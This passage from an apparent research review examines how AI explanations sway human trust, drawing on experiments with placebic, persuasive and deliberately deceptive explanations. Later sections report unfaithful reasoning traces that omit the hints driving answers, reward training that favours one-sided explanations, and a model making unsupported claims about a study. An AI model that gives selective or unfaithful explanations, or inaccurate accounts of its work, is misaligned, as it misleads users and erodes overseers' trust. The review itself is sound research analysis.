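In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this reasoning in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for the first steps. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so the process stopped early. Senders' expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Some senders therefore seem to have knowingly profited from the receivers' trust.

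The importance of repeated feedback in the disclosure game seems to conflict with Enke's finding that feedback didn't help. But the tasks were different, and receivers in that game had to learn only that silence usually means bad news. An AI user who never finds out whether an answer was right cannot learn even that.

What an explanation leaves out is also harder to notice than a missing accuracy figure. A buyer knows that a provider could have published its accuracy, but the loan applicant in the earlier example had no way of knowing that another true explanation mentioned her gender.

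People do sometimes suspect that a weak argument is the best one available. In the *weak evidence effect*, a weak argument for a claim makes people believe it less. A prosecutor who calls only one witness, with circumstantial evidence, might convince a juror that the defendant is innocent, because a prosecutor with better evidence would have used it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins studied this effect in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, using a game about five sticks hidden from a judge, each between 1 and 9 inches long. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each could show the judge one. One contestant wanted the judge to believe that the sticks' average length was more than 5 inches, and the other wanted the judge to believe it was less.

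Suppose the first contestant shows a 6-inch stick. At face value this is mild support, because the other four would average 5 inches if all lengths were equally likely, bringing the average of all five to 5.2. But if the contestant has shown the longest stick, the other four are no longer than 6 inches. If they are equally likely to be any length from 1 to 6, they average 3.5 inches, and all five average only 4.

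Barnett and colleagues express the judge's expectations with a parameter β:

probability of showing a stick ∝ (how persuasive the stick is at face value)^β

When β is 0, the contestant is equally likely to show any stick, and the judge can take the evidence literally. When β is very large, the contestant always shows the strongest stick. The judge then uses Bayes' rule to reason from the stick shown to the hidden ones.

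In the experiment, 723 people first predicted which stick from an example set each contestant would show. They then acted as judges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the sticks were long on average. The 67% who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence gave an average rating of 34.7 after seeing a weak stick in favour of "longer", well below the neutral point of 50. The other 33% gave an average of 50.1, so the weak stick hardly changed their judgement. The best-fitting model (β of about 2.3) classified nearly all of the first group as reasoning backwards from the contestant's motives and most of the second as reading the evidence literally.

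This is good evidence that many people can allow for selection, but the game made it unusually easy. Participants knew how many sticks there were, how long a stick could be and what each contestant wanted. They had also just thought about which stick a contestant would choose, which may have helped in the same way as rating the other lawyer's case. Barnett and colleagues don't claim that people reason like this spontaneously. Even under these conditions, a third of participants didn't expect contestants to show their strongest evidence.

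Also, the effect protects readers only against evidence that looks weak. A provider that can choose five successes from fifty cases can easily find impressive ones, and a fluent language model seldom gives obviously weak reasons.

Strong evidence can also arouse suspicion if it is too uniform. Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, showed 571 people a short article in which a journalist quoted two or three people about a political candidate or climate change. Readers were far more likely to call the journalist biased when all the quotations agreed than when one person dissented. In a companion study, 566 people played the journalist and chose up to three interviews to include. Most included the only dissenter, even when the other fourteen interviewees all agreed. They may have expected a unanimous article to look biased.

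A list of reasons that all favour an AI system's answer may provoke this suspicion less often. Perfors and colleagues asked their readers directly whether the journalist was biased, but people who use a chatbot to get something done don't usually face that question. Chatbot users may also be slower to suspect a motive in a program than in a journalist.

### The feeling of understanding

Selection neglect is a mistake about evidence. An explanation can also raise confidence by making readers feel they understand a system, whether or not they do.

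People are poor judges of their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002) in which participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them worked, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

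One possible reason is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Everyday language encourages this, since someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. A person who uses a chatbot every day could similarly mistake knowing how to get answers from it for knowing how it produces them.

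Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their first ratings before receiving any explanation, so the experiment doesn't establish that reading an explanation creates the illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues, however, that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a topic to them, as in an online video. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts, based on argument rather than experiment, that AI will make the problem worse, partly because people may believe that a source has given them a deep explanation when it is actually shallow.

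Derek Koehler concluded in a 1991 review that people also become more confident in a possibility after explaining why it might be true. He argued that the task makes them temporarily treat the possibility as true, which affects how they see the evidence. The review covered people who had to produce or imagine an explanation. Reading a chatbot's rationale takes less work, so the effect may be weaker, but following an argument for an answer also involves briefly supposing that the answer is right.

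A feeling of understanding leads to overconfidence in a system when readers move from "I can follow how it works" to "it works well". Lee and See warned about this inference from process to performance. Understanding doesn't automatically have this effect, since a reader who learns that a program sorts newsgroup messages by their headers understands it better and should trust it less.

Some evidence comes from people working with language models, but it concerns their confidence in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a conceptual review by Koch (2026), summarises two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on reasoning problems like those in American law school entrance tests. In the first study, people who used a language model scored about three points higher than a comparison standard but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Koch suggests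 that people judge their ability by the polished output they see. That may well be true, but people can overestimate their own scores while holding a reasonable view of the model.

Koch also describes a contrary result by von Zahn and colleagues, who found that explanations can improve people's judgment of what they know and when to hand a task to a machine. This happened when the explanations showed clearly how the model's reasoning differed from the person's own. Readers can compare such an explanation with their own thinking, but a merely fluent one only leaves them with the impression that they followed it.

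### Explanations with no content

If the mere presence of an explanation reassures people, an empty one should work almost as well as a real one. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues tested this on 120 people using a library photocopier. A researcher asked each person for permission to go first, giving no reason, a real reason or an empty one. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to the plain request and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing, 93% agreed.

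Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the idea to an AI setting. They asked 30 people to use what looked like a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, and another got real ones, such as how the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs. The third group got *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no information. For example, they were told that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

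| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. If explanations had no effect on the choice of lunch, a gap as large as the one between none and four would still arise by chance about 9% of the time. The difference in stated trust is harder to attribute to chance. However, all the participants had a background in information technology, and the task carried little risk.

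The placebic explanation for lunch also contained a real claim. People read that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but the group without explanations presumably did not see the promise of a better result. The four people who chose the salad after reading the explanation said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise and not to the word "since". A better test would give every group the promise and vary only the reason.

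Explanations that visibly make no sense can lead people to underrate a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested people with a system that classified images and explained each classification. When the explanations were weak and meant little to people, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they could see how it performed. Unlike the app's sentences, which sounded like ordinary reasons, these explanations evidently did not look like reasons a person would give.

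*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes a further experiment, which used *bogus explanations* that sounded plausible but had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The researchers gave 80 people the lyrics and a 20-second clip of each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest songs and asked whether the song had come first or last. Participants then saw predictions supposedly made by an AI system and could change their answers. The researchers had chosen the predictions so that exactly half were right. Half the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction, written by ChatGPT after the researchers told it that a randomly chosen line of the lyrics had influenced the prediction most.

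The bogus explanations did not make people follow the AI more. Seven of the 40 people who saw them switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only predictions. The placebo idea predicts the opposite, but a difference of three people could easily be chance. On average, people in both groups switched in about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Before seeing any AI predictions, the group with explanations got 70% of its answers right, compared with 63% for the other group, so it may have had less reason to switch.

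Stated trust showed the opposite pattern. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median score was −0.22 for people with explanations and −0.55 for people without, although only 31 participants filled in that questionnaire. Those who saw explanations were nevertheless more sceptical that the AI could predict the next winner of the contest. One participant noticed that different explanations contradicted each other. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned details missing from the system's inputs, such as the singer's delivery, when those inputs were supposedly only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

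Spillner and colleagues had expected people to use the AI's help more, because their pilot participants had found the task difficult. They suggest that people may have become attached to their own answers because they decided first. Most were also somewhat familiar with the contest and could listen to each song, which the AI supposedly couldn't do. The same explanations might be more persuasive to people who see the AI's answer before forming their own, or who can't judge it independently.

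## Persuasive and informative explanations: experiments with AI advice

Placebic and bogus explanations can at best reassure people, but ordinary explanations usually contain some real information, which might help a reader reject a wrong answer.

An explanation is *persuasive* if it raises acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, and *informative* if it widens the gap between them. Suppose an explanation changes the share of right answers that readers accept by Δa percentage points, and the share of wrong answers by Δb. Then

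persuasive effect = (Δa + Δb) / 2

informative effect = Δa − Δb

If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by 10 points each, its persuasive effect is 10 and its informative effect is 0. If acceptance rises by 15 points for right answers and 5 points for wrong ones, both effects are 10, so an explanation can be persuasive and informative at once. The argument about overconfidence is strongest where the persuasive effect is large and the informative effect is close to zero.

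### An AI no better than its users

In most early experiments on explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which people looked for fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. With an AI that much more accurate than its users, an explanation that only persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their accuracy and so looked like a success.

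Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

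For beer reviews and law school questions, these averages combined two opposite effects, since explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, the explanation raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the errors and became warier. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law school questions. An explanation's persuasiveness may therefore depend as much on what readers already know as on the explanation itself.

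### Paragraphs, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested chatbot-style answers. Each of their 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, with help from a fictional model called Theta that was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three web links, or with both. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so each explanation supported only that answer.

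| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Persuasive effect (points) | Informative effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | | |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | −1.9 | 16.2 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.7 | 14.0 |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding the explanation raised acceptance of both. The rise was larger for right answers, but with this number of participants the difference could be due to chance. The links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant.

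Participants evidently couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Their confidence in their own final answers rose in both cases. When Theta was wrong, their confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7, although fewer of those final answers were correct. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%, so the explanation made them less likely to look for information that could have corrected them.

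Participants clicked a link in only about a quarter of the responses that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Those who did were right 37.0% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's sources do not always do.

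Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share just under half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, and the questions they accompanied may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was a reliable sign of error here. A developer who removed such contradictions without correcting the answers would make the explanations more persuasive and less informative.

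### Science problems with a reasoning trace

Palod and colleagues compared more types of explanation, on problems that their participants could hardly solve alone. They gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants saw answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

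| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" | Persuasive effect (points) | Informative effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | | |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 1.2 | 8.8 |
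| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.0 | 14.6 |

The accuracy and recall figures elsewhere in the paper imply slightly different acceptance rates for wrong answers, with discrepancies of about one point.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, every kind of explanation helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the reasoning trace helped as much as the two-sided explanation. These results don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. What they call "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues attribute this to those participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups presumably knew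 just as little and did better because of what they read.

The figures are also too imprecise to rank the explanations. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments and has a standard error of about 5 points. An informative effect combines four such percentages, so its standard error is about 10 points, and even the largest effect in the table could be due to chance. The 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided explanations could also be due to chance. The best-supported result is that people accepted more right answers when they saw a trace or a one-sided explanation, but that increase is only about two standard errors from zero.

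People in the experiment were bad at this task whatever they saw. No group got more than 60.4% of its judgments right, when guessing would have given 50%. For problems this difficult, one-sided explanations seem to make people more willing to accept an answer without making them much better at judging it.

### Visual puzzles and law school questions

The same form of explanation can work well in one task and badly in another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested written explanations on visual puzzles and on law school questions. In the puzzles, people saw a grid of shapes with one panel missing and chose the panel that completed the pattern. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six of every ten items. The researchers measured *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants replaced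 with the right one. Recovering from an error is harder than rejecting a wrong answer, because a person can reject it and still choose another wrong one.

On the puzzles, people who saw a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, although they accepted 84.2% of its right answers. People who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option recovered from 37.5% of its errors. These differences weren't statistically significant. The explanation group also got its answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the probability group got its answers from a program built for such puzzles. Claude's wrong answers may simply have been more tempting.

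The law school questions gave the opposite result. All the AI answers there came from the same model, which the researchers call ChatGPT-5.

| What participants saw | AI's right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

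This is the clearest evidence that a model's own explanation can be informative. People who read the explanation accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. They were also the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

The result needs to be replicated, because it comes from 20 people and ten questions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error recovery and for accuracy, which suggests that one of them is a copying error. The result also conflicts with an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations brought no benefit on questions from the same test. Cohen and colleagues reused some of those explanations as their expert-written ones, which helped much less than the model's. Newer models may write explanations that are easier to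 follow.

The tasks may have produced different results because a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the text of a law school question, but has to translate sentences back into shapes to check a written account of a visual puzzle. The science problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment were also in words, but participants lacked the knowledge to check the steps. An explanation of a wrong answer is informative only if the reader can find a flaw in it.

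### Persuasive wording

If explanations work mainly by persuasion, stronger rhetoric should make people follow the AI more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Three groups saw GPT-4o's predictions with explanations in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. A fourth group saw only the predictions.

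The wording had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the effect shrank as the language became more extreme. The researchers had predicted that reliance would rise with persuasiveness. People took longer to decide after reading the exaggerated explanations and may have found them unconvincing. A plain explanation that sounds objective may therefore persuade people more than an exaggerated one.

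In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. This suggests but does not establish that the explanations were persuasive and slightly misleading. Unlike most chatbot users, participants also learned the right answer after every case.

The tone of AI advice can affect people's confidence separately from their accuracy. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged 40 claims before and after receiving AI advice in one of several rhetorical styles. Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, but the gain varied a good deal by style. Confidence rose with every style, including those that did not improve accuracy.

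### Explanations for false answers

Some researchers have deliberately produced explanations for false answers. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate how true news headlines or trivia statements were. Participants then saw an AI system label each statement true or false, with or without a reason, and could revise their rating. Half the labels were wrong. The researchers generated the reasons by having GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because", then kept the best-ranked results.

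False labels with an explanation changed people's beliefs more than either false labels alone or true labels with an honest explanation. The first comparison is better evidence of the explanation's effect, because only the explanation differs. In the second, many people may already have leaned towards the truth, so an honest explanation had less room to change their beliefs. Explanations whose reasons did not support the label were less convincing, so people paid some attention to the logic.

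At least one of the paper's trivia statements is mislabelled. Flight recorders are bright orange so that searchers can see them after a crash, but the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes an explanation giving the real colour and the reason for it as deceptive. If other items had the same fault, some of the "deceptive" explanations persuaded people because they were right. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises a later version of the work with nearly 600 participants and mentions only news headlines. It reports the same pattern, so the main finding probably doesn't depend on the trivia. It also reports that people who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more influenced by the misleading explanations.

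In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) varied the style of such explanations. Each of their 205 participants rated their trust in 40 AI answers on a seven-point scale. Ten answers were right and came with ordinary explanations, and 30 were wrong and came with explanations designed to convince. Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of their ratings. Those ratings averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

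Across all ratings, trust averaged about 4.75 for right answers and 4.38 for wrong ones, and Fan and colleagues conclude that most people can't detect a misleading explanation. These overall averages make people look worse at this than they were. When participants relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Participants also trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, though slightly more on hard ones. The experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added, because no group saw only the answers. It is more useful for comparing styles of explanation. For wrong answers, the most trusted explanations tended to cite studies or statistics in a neutral tone, while flattering or emotional ones were usually trusted less.

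### How much an answer does without an explanation

Some of the overconfidence that researchers attribute to explanations may come from the AI's answer itself. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in all. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, which gave brief answers that were nearly always wrong. The researchers chose these details because online text seldom mentions them.

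In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People who could consult the AI rated their confidence at 75.9 on average and got 10% right. Part of the difference in confidence could come from the 17% of questions that people without AI declined to answer, which they presumably rated low. But even if they had rated all of those at zero, their confidence in the rest would have averaged only about 36.

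Access to AI also nearly stopped people from admitting ignorance. In one experiment, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 44% to 3%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically. When people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but their confidence with AI hardly changed, at 73.5.

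A brief answer can therefore produce severe overconfidence without any argument in its favour. People had some reason to be confident, because language models usually answer factual questions correctly and nobody had said that these questions were exceptions. They mistakenly applied their general impression of AI to these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test answers with longer explanations, so their results don't show how much an explanation would have added.

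Other experiments suggest that adding an explanation often has a modest effect. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation raised confidence by half to three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Cohen and colleagues measured the effects of the answer and the explanation separately by having 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a picture highlighting parts of the puzzle.

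| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The answer improved people's accuracy without raising their confidence, while the explanation made them more confident but didn't improve their accuracy. The argument about selective explanations predicts this pattern, though the rise in confidence is small. There was also no group that only had another chance to think, which might have raised confidence too. The answer alone may have failed to raise confidence because people had already committed to their own answers and knew that the AI had been right only about 76% of the time.

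In a fact-checking experiment described by Sun, people who received an explanation of the AI's verdict were about as confident (5.70 out of 7) as people who received none (5.78). Explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for overconfidence. They seem to add most to it when people can't judge an answer by other means.

### Training on approval

Language models may learn to select reasons that please people, even if no one intends it, because developers train them partly on human approval. This method is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes its first steps, in which annotators rank outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness and the developer combines their rankings. The developer then trains a second program, the *reward model*, to predict these preferences, and adjusts the language model so that its outputs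 get higher predicted scores.

A little mathematics shows how this could magnify a mild preference. A common type of reward model gives each output a score r and assumes that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose raters choose a confident, one-sided explanation over an equally accurate one that admits a weakness 60% of the time. The scores must then differ by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If training reaches the best possible balance between the two, the result is

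odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

With β at 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that initially wrote both kinds of explanation equally often would now write the one-sided kind about 98% of the time. Actual training seldom reaches this optimum, and β varies, but a slight preference among raters for one-sided explanations can make a model much more likely to write them.

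It is less certain that raters prefer one-sided explanations. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate one with caveats, but it reports no new experiment. The helpfulness ratings that Palod and colleagues collected also suggest a preference for one-sided explanations. Participants called these helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83.0% of the time, more than any other kind, and called the actual reasoning traces helpful only 56.5% of the time. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they couldn't have recorded how the AI reached its answer.

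People's helpfulness ratings were also a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A developer who rewarded high ratings like these would reward explanations more for getting answers accepted than for helping people judge them correctly.

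Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch with 50 participants. They showed people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats and inserted a single error into some of the examples. In the most popular format, which got 26% of the votes, the model set out a plan and then carried it out. People reading this format found the faulty step 57.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for plain step-by-step reasoning, and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the sound examples, compared with 7.7%.

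The percentages are consistent with small counts, such as 12 out of 21 versus 21 out of 22 for finding the error. That difference is hard to attribute to chance. The false alarms are consistent with five versus two out of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the original answers were correct, so the experiment measures how well people find a flaw in the reasoning, not how well they decide whether to accept an answer. Plain reasoning was nearly as popular as the plan, with 22% of the votes, so people's preferences were not entirely at odds with what helped them.

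The most direct evidence on training comes from *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 2,452 volunteers decided whether short texts came from a person or an AI model. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 gave them hints about what to look for, but no verdict. The volunteers got 51.3% of their 21,263 decisions right, little better than chance. They were right about 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI texts.

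Such models do this task well alone, so the information was probably available to them. But their explanations tended to list signs of human authorship regardless of who wrote the text. This closely fits premise 2, since the choice of evidence depended little on the truth.

Shu and colleagues then trained a model to write explanations that lead to correct decisions:

1. They used the volunteers' decisions to train a small program that predicts how likely a person is to choose each verdict after seeing a given text and explanation.
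2. They had an open model, Qwen 3.6, write eight explanations for each text in a new set.
3. They scored each explanation by the logarithm of the predicted probability that a person would choose the correct verdict, with penalties for length and for moving too far from the original model.
4. They adjusted the model to write more explanations like the high-scoring ones.

New participants who read the resulting explanations were right 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than with the alternatives, which included training on human preferences and training the model to answer correctly itself. In a second task, people guessed which party a political speech came from and were right 61.7% of the time, over 10 points more than with explanations from a model that had only received instructions.

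An accuracy of 63.8% is still modest, and the method needs a large set of cases with known answers. But the result suggests that explanations can be poor because developers reward the wrong thing, not only because readers are careless. If a dishonest provider based the reward in step 3 on the verdict it wanted instead of the correct one, training would produce explanations that steered people towards that verdict, much as Li and Yin did with importance scores.

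### Unfaithful traces and developers' rules

A reasoning trace can also leave out what influenced the answer, even though the model writes the trace first. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time. Someone reading the other traces would have seen what looked like an independent solution. Both models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

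Palod and colleagues also cite research in which whether a trace was correct was only loosely related to whether the answer was correct. The DeepSeek R1 traces that their participants read had the largest informative effect in the table, though this could be chance. An unfaithful trace can still help a reader find an error in a calculation, but readers can't rely on it to show that the model took the answer from a hint. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention a related problem, *adversarial helpfulness*, in which an explanation makes a wrong prediction look correct.

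Some AI developers have published rules that directly address selective explanations. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and calls for Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat it as a form of lying when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change a user's understanding, and call for models to express uncertainty where appropriate.

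These rules describe what the developers want, and a model may not always follow them. They mainly cover deliberate deception. A model that lists signs of human authorship for every text, as those in Shu and colleagues' experiment tended to do, misleads its readers even if it has no intent to deceive. A developer would find this fault only by testing what people decide after reading the explanations.

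## Stating uncertainty alongside an explanation

If an explanation reads equally well for right and wrong answers, a number or phrase beside it, such as "70% sure", might still help readers tell them apart. Its value depends partly on what it refers to. Suppose a chatbot tells a translator that she can deduct a new laptop from her taxes, and gives three reasons. She might want to know how likely the tax office is to accept the deduction, whether the reasons are true and really led to the answer, or whether the chatbot is any good at her country's tax law.

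A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped to prepare the paper. The model gave accurate tables of results and three unsupported claims about the study's files and design, with no obvious difference in tone between them. This is a single incident, but it illustrates why one confidence score for a whole reply may be too low for the tables and too high for the claims. Sánchez recommends linking each claim to a document that a reader can check.

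### Expected calibration error

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a set of answers departs from this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

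ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

Suppose a system states 90% for 100 answers, of which 75 are right, and 60% for another 100, of which 60 are right. Then

ECE = ½ × |90 − 75| + ½ × |60 − 60| = 7.5 points

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so underconfidence could produce the same result. The error also depends on the choice of bins. If 75 of the answers at 60% had been right too, the error would be 15 points with two bins but zero with one, where the overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel out.

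A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still fail to show users which answers to doubt. The imaginary assistant from earlier, which is good at arithmetic and bad at local history, averages 60% accuracy on an equal mix of the two. If it stated 60% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but users would see the same score for its arithmetic answers as for its less reliable history answers.

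Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The assistant has an AUC of 0.5 when it always states 60%. If it instead stated its true accuracy in each subject, 90% for arithmetic and 30% for history, its calibration error would still be zero, but its AUC would rise to 0.81.

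### Getting a score from a language model

A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and use the highest as the model's confidence. For a longer answer, the developer can average the probabilities of its tokens.

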